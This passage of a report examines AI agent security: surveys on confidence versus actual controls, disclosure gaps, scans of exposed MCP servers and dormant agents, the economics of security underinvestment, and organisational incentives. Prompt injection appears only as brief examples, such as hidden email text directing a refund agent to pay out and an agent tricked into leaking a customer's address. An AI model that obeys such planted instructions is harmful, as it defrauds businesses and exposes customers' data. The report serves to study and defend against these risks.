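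The gap is widest for testing, at 55 points, but it compares confidence that tests would catch a failure with the use of a gate that automatically stops every bad release, without exceptions. At the shop, a test might show that a new version of the refund agent refunds the wrong item, and an employee might then cancel the release. The shop would lack the gate, but its confidence would be reasonable as long as the employee reads the results. Among organisations that move agent changes into production, 58% check each change against a fixed standard, about half of them by hand. The other 42% decide case by case or have no formal process, and their confidence is harder to justify.

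Harness concludes that two-thirds of organisations lack a fast enough way to shut agents down, but this counts only kill switches. In the survey, 39% reported having automated rollback. Respondents could choose several controls, so the share with at least one of the two could be between 39% and 72%. The upper figure would nearly match the 76% who were confident. The survey didn't time shutdowns, so it can't establish how many organisations can stop agents quickly, though figures from Monte Carlo, a data-monitoring company, also suggest that some can't.

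Respondents who were confident in their agents' security reported security events about as often as those who weren't. Of the 75% who called their agents secure from end to end, 88% reported at least one agent-related security event in the past year. The figure for all respondents was 87%, so it must have been about 84% for those who weren't confident. But because nearly everyone reported an event, the question doesn't distinguish well-protected organisations from badly protected ones. The events also varied in seriousness. 14% of respondents named exposure of customer data as the worst consequence of an incident, and another 14% only had to clean up internally.

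In an earlier version of its report, Harness also wrote that organisations with any given security control had incidents about as often as those without it. The current version leaves this out. The survey therefore provides no evidence that closing these gaps would reduce harm. Controls could still reduce incidents without this showing in the data, because organisations may add them after an incident, and those that monitor their agents notice incidents that others miss.

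Answers about controls also depend on whom a survey asks. SANS Institute, which trains security staff, asked senior security leaders and practitioners the same question. Half of the leaders reported a formal programme for managing AI risk, compared with 36% of the practitioners. SANS treats this as a real difference in perception, but the leaders were a separate group, so some of the 14-point gap may come from differences between the two groups' employers. Harness combined engineers and leaders in one sample, and a leader who has approved a control may count it as present before the engineers have built it.

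### What developers publish about their agents

For *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) searched for public safety information on 30 prominent agents. Only four had their own system card, a formal document on the safety and evaluation of the agent as well as the model inside it: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. The team found no results from the developer's own safety tests for 25 agents, and nothing about third-party testing for 23.

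The team, led from Cambridge, began with 95 candidates that language models had found through web research. It kept general-purpose agents that could work with little supervision and that the public could use without programming, provided they had a large audience or a major developer. Seven of the researchers then filled in 45 fields for each agent, using only public material available by the end of 2025, and at least one other person reviewed each entry. Developers had four weeks to send corrections. Only 23% responded at all, and only four of the 30 gave substantive comments.

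Eight of the 45 fields concern safety, and 135 of their 240 entries across the 30 agents are empty. An empty entry means that the researchers found nothing public. They used "None" when they could confirm that an agent lacked something. A developer may have tested its agent thoroughly and kept the results private because they would help attackers or competitors. HubSpot, for example, had an outside company test its Breeze agents for weaknesses but published neither the method nor the results.

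Missing information is even weaker evidence about agents that customers configure themselves. Seven of the 13 business platforms in the Index describe guardrails that customers can set up but don't mention a sandbox. A platform's public documents don't show whether a particular customer has added strict limits or none at all. The Index also leaves out agents that companies build for internal use and agents for a single field, so it wouldn't include the shop's refund agent or many of the agents in Pan and colleagues' survey.

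The missing disclosures still matter to anyone deciding whether to trust an agent. According to the University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds*, 13 of the 30 agents had "frontier levels" of autonomy, and developers had disclosed safety evaluations of the agent itself for only four of those 13. A buyer can't tell from public documents whether the other nine were tested well, poorly or not at all.

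### Controls made for agents, and controls borrowed from elsewhere

Many of the controls that protect agents were designed for other purposes. Lenny Zeltser and Sounil Yu asked over 300 security professionals how their organisations secure AI and published the answers as the AI Security Decisions Report in September 2026. Zeltser (2026) writes in *My Favorite Findings From the AI Security Decisions Report* that respondents relied most on general security tools they already had, followed by features built in by AI and cloud providers, then controls their organisations had made themselves, and lastly products designed specifically for AI security.

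Survey respondents also reported which parts of an AI system had dedicated controls, meaning controls set up specifically for that part. Three parts that agents depend on were the least likely to have them: the software that connects the model to its tools, the data passing through the agent as it works, and the identity under which it acts. More general controls may still protect these parts. If the shop's payment system already rejects refunds above the order price, it will do so whether an employee or an agent requests them. But an email filter that looks for viruses would let through white text telling the agent to pay £400.

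Participants volunteered after SANS Institute (2026) publicised an open call in July. People who answer a survey about AI security probably think about it more than their colleagues do, so their organisations may be better protected than most.

A survey by Postman, which sells tools for building and testing APIs (the interfaces through which one program uses another), gives more detail on the identity problem. *AI agent API security hasn't caught up with agents already running* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that about four in ten of the nearly 9,000 developers, architects and executives surveyed hadn't worked out how agents should identify themselves and log in. Three in ten let agents use the same credentials as any other program. If the refund agent shares a key with the shop's stock-checking script, the shop can't cut off the agent without also stopping the script, and it can't tell from its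 logs which of them requested a refund.

Only a quarter of the organisations had agents calling their APIs in production, so the four in ten without a plan could all be among the other three-quarters, some of which may not need one yet. But only 9% had a process for retiring agents. Assuming both percentages cover the same respondents, even if all of that 9% had agents in production, nearly two-thirds of the organisations with such agents would still have no process for retiring them.

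Keeping better track of agents didn't prevent shared credentials. Companies that design their APIs before the software around them were more likely to keep a list of agents, name an owner for each and give every agent its own identity. Yet 43.2% of them let agents share ordinary credentials, compared with 23.0% of companies that don't design APIs first. They also ran many more agents, which gave them more opportunities to share. Postman notes that the respondents from these companies included more executives and directors, who may not know what their teams do day to day.

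### What inspectors and scans found

The most thorough audit evidence comes from the US government, although it covers AI in general. In *Cybersecurity of Artificial Intelligence Technology at USDA* (2026), the Department of Agriculture's Office of Inspector General examined all 82 AI uses that the department listed as operational. The department had put 73 of them into operation without the authorisation its own rules require. Two of the other nine lacked some required documents in the department's tracking system.

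An authorisation is a senior official's decision to accept a system's risks after reviewing its security. A system without one may still have passwords, logs and limits on access, but no senior official has confirmed that these are adequate. The inspectors therefore found a failure of governance in 89% of cases, but they can't say how many of the 73 systems an attacker could have got into.

They also couldn't confirm that the list of 82 was complete, because the department relied on the people running each system to report it once a year. GAO (2026), the audit office of the US Congress, found a similar problem at the tax agency, whose inventory of AI applications was incomplete. The missing items included several tools that help build criminal cases. These two cases show how easily an organisation can lose track of its AI, though not how many of the confident companies in Harness's survey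 are wrong.

Researchers can test some controls without anyone's cooperation, because many of the tools that agents use are on the public internet. *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found 7,973 live servers that offer tools through the Model Context Protocol. On 40.55% of them, anyone could use the tools without logging in. Most of the open servers in a random sample were tests or demonstrations with no apparent sensitive data, but one was an internal customer database that a company had left open by mistake, exposing more than 5,000 records with names, phone numbers and addresses.

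Servers that require a login can still be insecure. Zhou and colleagues also tested 119 servers that used OAuth, a standard way to let one program act on a user's behalf without sharing a password, and found at least one flaw in each. The result may not hold for all OAuth servers, because they had to leave out 316 with strict company access controls, which were probably among the better protected.

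*Exposed by Design* (Padilla, 2026) reports a much higher figure, with no OAuth on 91.8% of 414 servers tested in July 2026. But a server without OAuth may still require a fixed key. In the larger scan by Zhou and colleagues, about 70% of servers had no OAuth, including 29% protected by a key or token. Padilla, an independent researcher, also found that 41.6% of servers disappeared within three days and took this as a sign that developers were releasing them without a security review, but short-lived demonstrations would produce the same pattern. The 68 reportable vulnerabilities are stronger evidence because Padilla found them by testing how the servers behaved.

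Security companies can see agents that are hidden from the public internet. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Forgotten AI agents may still access sensitive company data* that Arrakis Security examined thousands of agents in its customers' live systems over 12 weeks. About 76% of the agents that were switched on hadn't run for 60 days but still had their credentials and connections. Outsiders could start about a quarter of these dormant agents by sending a message to a web address that didn't check who had sent it. If the shop had built a separate refund agent for Christmas and forgotten it, a stranger might still be able to start it in June.

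Some of those agents may run only once a quarter, so 60 days of inactivity doesn't always mean a company has forgotten them. Still, 44% hadn't run for 180 days, which fits with Postman's finding that few companies have a process for retiring agents. Arrakis also found that 99.4% of agents connected to a sensitive service had no "verified" protection against data loss on that connection. That figure deserves more caution, because Arrakis counted marketing platforms as sensitive, and protection it couldn't verify may still have existed.

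Nudge Security's records help explain why an organisation might miscount its agents. Among its customers with at least one agent, the median had seven, and more than half had agents on two or more platforms, according to *AI agents inherit employee access, and nobody's watching how they use it* (Markovic, 2026). The agents often ran on the login of the employee who had built them. When they do, the company's logs attribute the agent's actions to the employee, and a security team that searches for new accounts won't find the agent. Nudge and Arrakis both sell products for finding such problems, and their customers may have more agents than most companies.

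These gaps can exist despite Anthropic's estimate that about 80% of tool calls came from agents with at least one safeguard, because the estimate counts calls, not agents. One agent that makes 1,000 calls counts as much as 1,000 agents that make one each, and a forgotten agent that makes no calls isn't counted. A single safeguard is also enough to be included in the 80%, so an agent that asks for approval before spending money would qualify even if anyone could start it from outside.

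Outside ratings have similar limits. Help Net Security's *Only 11% of production agents pass the AI agent security bar* (2026) reports that few agents passed one rating method, but a customer's set-up can be safer or riskier than the platform's default settings.

### Which evidence shows the most?

For the question of whether a control exists, the sources rank roughly as follows, from strongest to weakest:

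| Evidence | Sources | What it can show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspections with access to records and staff | USDA Office of Inspector General; GAO | Whether an organisation took required steps | Two government agencies, and AI in general |
| Researchers' tests of live servers | Zhou and colleagues; Padilla | Whether a stranger can get in | Cover tools, many of them demonstrations |
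| Security companies' scans of customers' systems | Pogorelec on Arrakis; Markovic on Nudge | How companies have set up real agents | Customers only; the seller decides what counts as a fault |
| Public documents | Staufer and colleagues | What developers disclose | Can't reveal private controls |
| Surveys | Harness; Zeltser; Pogorelec on Postman | What people believe and report | Nobody checks the answers |

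The order would be different for the gap between confidence and controls, because only the surveys measured confidence. Harness asked the same people about both their confidence and their controls. The gap looks too small when an engineer wrongly thinks her company has a kill switch, and too large when she doesn't know about one that exists. A better study would ask people how confident they are and then try to shut down one of their agents.

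### Does a low priority predict a missing control?

Nobody seems to have directly tested how builders' priorities relate to the controls in their agents. That would require asking builders to rank their priorities and then inspecting the agents they built. Pan and colleagues asked about both priorities and design, but only one builder with a deployed agent put governance first, too few for a comparison. The inspections and scans recorded controls but not what anyone had considered important beforehand.

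The USDA Office of Inspector General comes closest to linking missing controls to low priority. It blames the missing authorisations on a process that "prioritized AI implementation over cybersecurity and governance controls". The explanation is plausible and comes from inspectors who interviewed the officials involved, and the department agreed with the findings. But the inspectors judged the department's priorities partly by what it had failed to do, and they had no similar department that put controls first to compare it with.

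The AI Security Decisions Report, by contrast, found that respondents' most common worries were the data passing through agents and the identities under which agents act, and that both were among the parts least likely to have dedicated controls. Zeltser suggests that existing tools haven't caught up with these parts. Respondents may also worry about them because they know the controls are missing.

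Clear responsibility may predict whether an organisation has controls better than concern does. About one in eight respondents (only about 40 people) said their organisation hadn't established who was accountable for AI security decisions. Compared with respondents whose chief information security officer was accountable, they were about twice as likely to report no dedicated control for any part of their AI systems. However, a small or inexperienced company could easily lack both a responsible person and dedicated controls without one causing the other.

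## When does it pay a company to build fewer controls than society needs?

A company that considers only its own costs will build too few controls when other people bear much of the loss from a failure. Their share of the loss can vary between failures of the same agent. If a fraudster gets £400 out of the refund agent, the shop loses the money, so it has a good reason to cap refunds. But if a hostile email makes the agent reveal a customer's address, the customer may face months of fraud or harassment while the shop loses a few sales. The shop may spend too little on preventing leaks even if its managers fully understand the risk.

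### Who can prevent the loss, and who bears it

Ross Anderson's *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001) argued that bad incentives cause at least as much insecurity as bad technology. Its main example was fraud at cash machines. When an American customer disputed a withdrawal, the bank had to prove that the customer was mistaken or lying. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, the customer had to prove the bank wrong, which was almost impossible. Banks in those three countries became careless, and fraud became widespread.

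American banks had much less fraud even though they spent less on security. Bearing the loss may therefore affect how well a company spends on security, as well as how much. The comparison covers only four countries, whose banks may have differed in other ways.

Anderson also cites the economist Hal Varian's point that a computer's owner might happily pay $100 for software that protects the computer, but would hardly pay $1 to stop attackers from using it against Amazon. The owner of a hijacked agent that sends fraudulent emails to strangers is in a similar position.

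Connected systems make this worse, because one company's protection also makes its neighbours safer. Lelarge (2012, *Coordination in Network Security Games*) modelled companies that can infect one another and found that they always invest less than would be best for the group. Companies can also spend more than is best for society, for example if their defences mainly send attackers to a less protected rival.

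### How much would a company spend?

Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, provided the standard model of this decision. It uses these symbols:

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| *t* | Probability that someone attacks |
| *v* | Vulnerability: probability that an attack succeeds if the company spends nothing more on security |
| λ | Money the company loses if an attack succeeds |
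| *L* | *t* × λ, the loss adjusted for the chance of an attack |
| *z* | Extra money the company spends on security |
| *S*(*z*, *v*) | Probability that an attack succeeds after the company has spent *z* |

Without extra spending, the expected loss is *vL*. Spending *z* reduces it to *S*(*z*, *v*) × *L*, so the company's net benefit is [*v* − *S*(*z*, *v*)] × *L* − *z*. Gordon and Loeb assume that each additional dollar reduces the risk by less than the one before. The company should therefore keep spending until the last dollar reduces its expected loss by one dollar.

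Suppose an attack is certain (*t* = 1) and has a 20% chance of succeeding, and that a breach costs $1,000,000 in all. Spending *z* dollars cuts the chance of success to 0.2/(1 + *z*/10,000). These numbers are illustrative. Let *f* be the fraction of the loss the company bears. Gordon and Loeb don't need *f*, because their λ includes only the company's own loss.

The company wants to minimise its spending plus its share of the expected loss:

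*z* + *f* × 200,000/(1 + *z*/10,000)

One more dollar of spending reduces the second term by 20*f*/(1 + *z*/10,000)² dollars. Setting this equal to one gives:

*z* = 10,000 × (√(20*f*) − 1)

If the company bears the whole loss, √20 is about 4.47, so it spends about $34,700. If it bears a fifth, √4 is 2 and it spends $10,000. If it bears a twentieth, √1 is 1 and it spends nothing, because even the first dollar would save it no more than a dollar.

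| Share the company bears | Its best spending | Remaining chance of a breach | Spending plus expected loss for everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | $34,700 | 4.5% | $79,400 |
| A fifth | $10,000 | 10% | $110,000 |
| A twentieth | $0 | 20% | $200,000 |

If the company that bears a fifth of the losses raised its spending by $24,700, to $34,700, its own expected loss would fall by only $11,100, while other people's would fall by $44,200. The company would lose money on the extra protection, even though the total benefit exceeds the cost.

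Even the company that bears the whole loss leaves a 4.5% chance of a breach, because reducing it further would cost more than it would save. A missing control therefore does not by itself show that a company has spent too little.

The price of protection matters too. If the same protection cost a tenth as much, the company that bears a twentieth of the loss would spend about $2,200 and cut the chance of a breach to 6.3%. This helps explain why a company might spend an afternoon adding a refund cap but refuse to pay for months of security testing.

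### Delay and lost capability

Security work can also cost a company sales if it delays a launch or makes the agent less useful. Ebel and Mitra (2022), in *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity*, multiply the defender's effort by a unit cost, *d*, which offers a simple way to include these losses. If every dollar spent on security costs another dollar in lost sales, *d* is 2. The company then minimises:

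*dz* + *f* × 200,000/(1 + *z*/10,000)

Its best spending becomes 10,000 × (√(20*f*/*d*) − 1), or zero if that is negative. With *d* = 2, the company that bears the whole loss spends $21,600 instead of $34,700, leaving a 6.3% chance of a breach. The company that bears a fifth of the loss spends $4,100, leaving a 14.1% chance, and any company that bears a tenth or less spends nothing.

Some delays cost the same however much the company spends on security. Suppose any security work would postpone the launch by three days, and each day would cost $4,000 in profit. Before counting the delay, the company that bears a fifth of security losses is only $10,000 better off spending $10,000 on security than spending nothing, so it would skip the work to avoid the $12,000 delay. The company that bears all the losses gains about $120,600 from its security spending and would accept a delay of up to 30 days.

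Spending less on controls isn't always bad for society, because customers also lose out when controls delay a useful agent or limit what it can do. But some of what the company loses simply goes to a rival. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that developers who delay a release for more testing risk losing market share to less cautious competitors. Anderson similarly argues that in software markets where early leaders tend to keep their customers, it is "perfectly rational" to ship a product before it is right and fix it by version three.

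The same reasoning applies to human checks. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026), a company checks an agent's work only if the check costs less than the company is prepared to pay. Checks cost more when reviewers' wages are higher or mistakes take longer to show up, and less when reviewers have more experience. At the shop, a two-minute check by someone earning £15 an hour costs 50p. If an unchecked reply causes £1 of harm on average but the shop bears only 20p of it, it saves money by skipping the check.

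### What buyers can't see

Buyers could make security profitable by paying more for it, but only if they can tell which products are secure. Anderson uses the economist George Akerlof's example of a used-car market with 100 good cars worth $3,000 each and 100 bad ones worth $1,000. Sellers know which is which, but buyers don't, so at first they offer the average of $2,000. Owners of good cars won't sell at that price. Buyers notice that only bad cars are for sale, and the price falls to $1,000.

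Suppose two suppliers offer the shop a refund agent. In a week's trial, the shop can compare their prices, time their replies and count their mistakes. It can't tell which agent would resist a hidden instruction that nobody has sent yet. If the more secure agent costs more, the shop has no visible reason to choose it. A supplier who wants the contract therefore has a commercial reason to put accuracy, speed and price first, even if it cares about security.

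The AI Agent Index showed that developers publish safety test results for few of their agents, so public information rarely helps. The problem also arises when agents choose other agents. *Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons* (2026) gives the example of an agent that delegates part of a contract review to another it finds in a registry. The second agent advertises the right skill, but it runs on a cheaper model that writes fluent legal prose without reliably tracking who owes what to whom.

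A certificate helps only if a bad supplier can't easily get one. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) argues that audits are valuable as signals because they are hard to fake. But in Anderson's experience with the Common Criteria, an international scheme for evaluating security products, suppliers chose and paid their own evaluators, so they had a reason to look for the most lenient one.

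### The 37% limit

Gordon and Loeb are best known for a limit on how much a company should spend. They examined two families of formulas for the chance that an attack succeeds:

- *v*/(α*z* + 1)^β, where α is above zero and β is at least 1
- *v*^(α*z* + 1), where α is above zero

Here α and β measure how effective the spending is. In both families, the best spending is below 1/*e*, or about 37%, of the expected loss. The worked example uses the first family with α = 1/10,000 and β = 1, and for β = 1 the limit is 25%. The company that bears the whole loss spends 17% of its expected loss, and the one that bears a fifth spends exactly 25% of its own, smaller expected loss.

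The 37% limit applies to the company's own expected loss. In the example, a company that bears a fifth of the loss expects to lose $40,000, so its limit is $14,700. That is less than half of what would be best for everyone, and the company's best spending may be lower still. In the second family, the best spending can be zero for a very vulnerable system, because protecting it costs too much for the benefit.

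Lelarge showed that the limit holds more generally if the breach probability is "log-convex" in spending, meaning that each extra dollar removes no larger a proportion of the remaining risk than the one before. Let *S*\* be the chance of a breach that remains at the best spending, *z*\*. The last dollar reduces the expected loss by exactly one dollar, so it removes a proportion 1/(*LS*\*) of the remaining risk. Every earlier dollar removed at least that proportion, so *S*\* is at most *v* × *e*^(−*y*), where *y* = *z*\*/(*LS*\*). Since *z*\* = *y* × *LS*\*, it is at most *vL* × *ye*^(−*y*). The largest possible value of *ye*^(−*y*) is 1/*e*, so *z*\* is at most *vL*/*e*.

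The result also requires a company that cares only about average losses and can increase its spending gradually, without fixed costs. The result can fail without the last condition. If a control costs $150,000, can't be bought in parts and eliminates an expected loss of $200,000, the company should buy it, although it costs 75% of the loss.

Gordon and Loeb left open whether the limit held for every formula that met their basic assumptions. Willemson (2006), in *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment*, showed that it doesn't, using the formula *v*(1 − *z*/*b*)^*k*, where *b* is the amount that would remove the threat entirely and *k* controls how quickly the risk falls. For *k* just above 2, the best spending can approach 50% of the expected loss. He then adjusted the formula slightly to meet all of Gordon and Loeb's assumptions, and the result still held. Without one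 technical condition on the smoothness of the curve, *k* can be close to 1 and the best spending can approach 100%.

Some controls on agents may fit Willemson's formula better than Gordon and Loeb's. A refund cap, for example, removes the risk of large fraudulent refunds all at once instead of gradually. The 37% figure is therefore a poor basis for an agent's security budget.

### Where agents don't fit the model

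Gordon and Loeb's model needs the probability of an attack and the probability that it succeeds, and they admit that there is no simple way to find either. Prompt injection shows how uncertain the probability of success can be. *SecPO* (2026) tested three attacks that adapt to the defence on two language models trained to resist prompt injection. The most successful attack worked 13.3% of the time on one model and 94.0% on the other. In the worked example, the best spending is about $26,500 if *v* is the lower figure and $87,000 if it is the higher one. Success rates in a test aren't the same as a company's real risk, but a builder who doesn't know which figure is closer to that risk can't calculate a sensible budget.

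In Gordon and Loeb's model, attackers also don't respond to what the company does. Ebel and Mitra let the attacker choose how many attempts to make, based on the cost of each attempt and the gain from a success. A low chance of success per attempt then offers less protection because the attacker can try again, like the fraudster who sends 20 differently worded emails. Ebel and Mitra found that the defender's best level of spending is generally well above that in Gordon and Loeb's model. A small change in the system's initial vulnerability can also sharply change the best decision.

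Timing also matters, because attacks often come in bursts, for example after someone discovers a new weakness, and defences become outdated. Callegaro, Fontana and colleagues (2025) added both features in *A stochastic Gordon-Loeb model for optimal cybersecurity investment under clustered attacks*. In their simulations, companies did better by adjusting their spending as attacks arrived than by following a fixed plan. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) also lets attackers become more capable over time, but how fast they improve remains an open problem.

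Gordon and Loeb also exclude catastrophic losses, because few companies would treat a small chance of ruin like an ordinary cost. A company can't lose more than it owns. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) explains that lawyers call a company "judgment-proof" if it lacks the assets to compensate its victims fully. Suppose a failure has a 0.2% chance of causing $100 million in harm. The expected loss is $200,000, as in the worked example. But a company worth $5 million can lose at most $5 million, so its own expected loss is at most $10,000. If spending reduces the risk at the same rate as before, the company will spend nothing. This effect is partly offset because money spent on precautions may be money that the victims would otherwise have received, which makes precautions cheaper for a company close to ruin.

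The model also lets a company reduce only the chance that an attack succeeds. In practice, a builder can reduce the damage too, by giving the agent read-only access, or avoid the risk by not deploying it.

### How part of the loss returns to the company

Companies often bear more of the loss than first appears. Customers may leave after a breach, contracts may require a supplier to pay for the damage, and large customers may refuse to buy without evidence of good security. In the worked example, raising the company's share of the loss from a fifth to a half would increase its best level of spending from $10,000 to $21,600 and reduce the chance of a breach from 10% to 6.3%.

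*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a provider that supplies a language model to several competing companies. An accident can harm one of these companies, as when a travel agency's chatbot gives unqualified legal advice and damages the agency's reputation. A company with fewer such accidents has lower costs and can take business from its rivals. In the model, competition therefore generally leads these companies to invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's combined profit. The provider may still invest too little, because the companies that use its model keep part of the benefit of its investment.

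Tsoy's result is a serious objection to the idea that markets always neglect safety, but it is theoretical, covers ordinary accidents rather than catastrophes, and assumes that accidents cost the companies money through lost reputation or penalties. That assumption is weakest when victims don't know what happened. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that companies have less reason to prevent harm that is spread over many people, appears late or is hard to trace. A customer whose address leaked through the refund agent may never connect the resulting fraud with the shop.

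Contracts best protect customers who can negotiate. A bank buying an agent can demand security tests and compensation for a breach, which fits LangChain's finding that security ranked higher in large firms. A small shop usually has to accept the supplier's standard terms. Its own customers aren't party to that contract, so how much of their loss the supplier bears depends largely on liability law and regulation.

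## How do deadlines, targets and accountability affect what gets built?

A company that bears the whole loss from a failure may still build too few controls, because the person who decides on them has different incentives. Suppose the refund agent is due to launch on the last day of the quarter, with a weakness that has a 5% chance of causing a leak that would cost the shop £100,000, an expected loss of £5,000. Fixing the weakness would take two weeks and cost £2,000, including lost sales, so the shop would gain by waiting. But the product manager, who decides what the team builds and when it launches, gets a £1,000 bonus only if the agent launches this quarter. If customers' addresses leak a year later, she keeps the bonus and may have moved to another job.

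### What teams can measure

When Pan and colleagues asked people why they had built their deployed agents, 80% of 66 respondents ticked higher productivity. Only 12%, or eight people, ticked risk mitigation (95% interval 6% to 22%). They link the difference to how easily each benefit can be measured. A team can see time savings immediately by timing a job with and without the agent, but it takes much longer to show a reduction in risk. One team's AI agent for insurance got feedback only through delayed consequences, such as financial losses or late approvals for patients.

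Risk mitigation here means a benefit the agent brings to the business, such as catching fraud, so the 12% doesn't show how many builders cared about the risks of the agent itself. But those risks are just as hard to measure, and that difficulty affects which controls look worthwhile.

If a control cut serious frauds at the shop from an average of one a year to one every ten years, the share of quarters with no serious fraud would rise from about 78% to about 98%. A manager who sees one quarter without a serious fraud can therefore hardly tell whether the team built the control. But if the control is an approval rule that takes up seven hours of staff time a day, those hours appear in the first week's figures. A team with a quarterly target for hours saved has a reason to drop the rule, even if it saves the shop money over several years.

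People at technology companies have described the same problem in AI ethics work, which covers fairness and privacy as well as security. For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), Ali, Christin and colleagues interviewed 25 people, most of whom worked on ethics at such companies. Several described "North Star" metrics, the main numbers by which a company judges its teams, such as revenue or monthly users. One intern's job was to find proof that slowing a product down would save more money than it lost, but he didn't recall seeing any evidence that strong while he worked there.

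*Minimum Viable Ethics* (Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer, 2024) reports similar accounts from 26 people at eight technology companies. One said that preventing a possible harm couldn't compete with a promise to add 20% to the main target by the end of the third quarter. These staff had much more influence over measuring problems than fixing them, because measuring doesn't interfere with anyone else's goals. One team got a fairness metric into its company's testing platform but found it harder to get people to act on it.

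Security may have a stronger position than ethics in these companies. A breach is easier to recognise than an unfair recommendation, and some companies already required a security review before launch. But prevented breaches are as hard to count as other prevented harms.

Targets can also encourage work on controls. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 161 studies and found that some companies had made good documentation part of employees' performance targets, which kept people working on it even though it took a lot of effort. According to other studies in the review, documentation can become a box-ticking exercise. A team could likewise meet a target for the number of security tests by running many easy ones.

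### Promotions and launch dates

Product managers see these pressures unusually clearly because they are responsible for getting products ready to launch. For *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers* (2025), Smith, Luka and colleagues interviewed 25 product managers in the United States and surveyed 303 people in product-related jobs, mostly in the United States and Britain. Google funded the study. One interviewee complained that "promotions and rewards are very tied to shipping stuff", so people who can't launch their product can't get promoted.

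In the survey, 37% of respondents selected a lack of incentives as an obstacle to using generative AI responsibly, and 77% selected a lack of clarity about what responsibility looks like. Incentives are therefore only part of the explanation. Even a manager who is willing to delay a launch needs to know what to test, and one interviewee said that many people didn't know.

The steps respondents had taken fit the idea that measures are easier to adopt when they need little time and few resources. Some 47% had considered data privacy and taken steps to protect it, which one person can often do without delaying anything. Only 14% had carried out adversarial testing, in which people attack a system to find its weaknesses. Such testing takes specialists, tools and usually a senior manager's approval. But nearly a quarter of the respondents worked in product marketing, and some of them may never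 have had a system to test.

In the survey, clear incentives were associated with audits and adversarial testing, but had no statistically significant link with protecting privacy. Smith and colleagues conclude that costly measures depend more on what the organisation rewards. Their largest result was that respondents whose organisation had a written policy on generative AI had 14.4 times the odds of reporting adversarial testing.

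Smith and colleagues overstate the effect when they say a policy makes such testing up to fourteen times more likely, because 14.4 is a ratio of odds, not of probabilities. If 4% of people without a policy did such testing, 14.4 times the odds would mean that 38% of people with one did, which is about nine times the share. The policy also may not be the cause, since a company that worries about attacks is more likely both to write a policy and to pay for tests.

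Deng and colleagues reviewed 161 studies, and more than 120 of them mention that companies give responsible-AI work a lower priority than other AI development. Several describe leaders who objected to this work when it would cost money or delay a launch. Product teams often set the timetable, which left time for only a superficial evaluation.

These studies aren't 120 independent measurements of the same thing. Most relied on interviews, often with people whose job was responsible AI, who may notice its neglect more readily than a finance director would. Companies have also created more specialist jobs and formal processes since 2023, so low priority doesn't mean nothing has improved.

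*Beyond the Algorithm* (2026) attributes ethical shortcomings less to individual indifference than to deadlines, funding expectations and performance targets that narrow people's attention. This is plausible, but it is hard to tell from interviews whether pressure caused the shortcomings or people are using it as an excuse.

### Did companies deploy agents too fast?

The main evidence about deadlines for agents comes from Monte Carlo, a company that sells monitoring software. Its *Agents in Production* (2026) covers 260 builders and leaders at organisations with at least 1,000 employees. *New Monte Carlo Research* (Sekuj, 2026) reports that 64% said their organisation had deployed agents before the teams supporting them felt fully prepared. Among software developers and engineers, the figure was 75%.

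"Fully prepared" is a high standard that some teams would probably miss with any new technology, but builders also reported more specific problems. Among builders who thought deployment had been too fast, 63% had discovered an agent accessing data or systems they hadn't known about, and 36% couldn't disable or roll back a failing agent within minutes. In addition, 70% expected to rebuild significant parts of systems they had already released.

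Sekuj attributes these problems to speed, but gives no comparable figures for builders who were satisfied with the pace. If 60% of them had also discovered unexpected access, haste would explain very little. A team may also rebuild an early version because it has learned what customers want or because a better model has come out, so rebuilding is not clear evidence of haste.

Leaders had a more favourable view of their organisations than builders did. Among leaders, 58% said their organisation had documented and agreed criteria for when an agent was ready for real use, compared with 46% of builders. Leaders were also more likely to report automated rollback and reviews after incidents. Builders more often learned about a failure from a customer's complaint (52%) or an engineer's manual work (42%) than from automated detection.

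The 12-point gap between leaders and builders over readiness criteria is weak evidence by itself. Even if half of the 260 respondents were leaders, chance would produce a gap at least that large about one time in twenty. The leaders and builders may also have worked for different companies. But a real difference would matter for deadlines, because a vice president who thinks the criteria exist may set a launch date assuming someone will apply them, when the engineers have none.

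Among senior leaders, 82% said they had clear authority to intervene, and 50% had discovered an agent accessing data or systems they hadn't known about. A leader can have the authority to stop an agent without knowing what it is doing, so the two answers are compatible, although Sekuj calls them a paradox. Discovering the access may even be a sign of good monitoring.

### Does shared accountability help?

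Where engineering alone was accountable for an agent's failures, Monte Carlo found that 70% of builders expected a significant rebuild, compared with 22% where engineering and leadership explicitly shared accountability. The corresponding figures for unauthorised access were 63% and 39%.

| Group | Discovered unknown or unauthorised access | Expected a significant rebuild |
|---|---|---|
| Builders who said deployment was too fast | 63% | 70% |
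| Builders where engineering alone was accountable | 63% | 70% |
| Builders where engineering and leadership shared accountability | 39% | 22% |

The first two rows are identical, although they describe different groups. This could be a coincidence, the groups could consist largely of the same people, or someone could have copied one group's results to the other by mistake. If the figures belong only to builders who thought deployment was too fast, the comparison between the two kinds of accountability has no basis.

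Sekuj also uses different wording, referring to access that builders "weren't aware of" for the first group and to "unauthorized" access when discussing accountability. The two aren't the same, because an agent may have permission to read a database that its builder has forgotten about.

Sekuj also doesn't report how many builders shared accountability with leadership. If there were only 18, then 22% would be four people, with a 95% interval of 9% to 45%. Even the upper end is well below 70%, so the group's small size probably wouldn't explain the whole difference.

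Even if the figures are correct, they don't show that sharing accountability prevents problems. Suppose 100 careful companies each have a 20% chance of needing a rebuild, and 100 hurried companies each have a 75% chance, whether or not they share accountability with leadership. Ninety of the careful companies share it, but only five of the hurried ones do. About 23% of the companies with shared accountability would need a rebuild, compared with 70% of the others. This is almost exactly Monte Carlo's result, although sharing accountability has no effect in the example.

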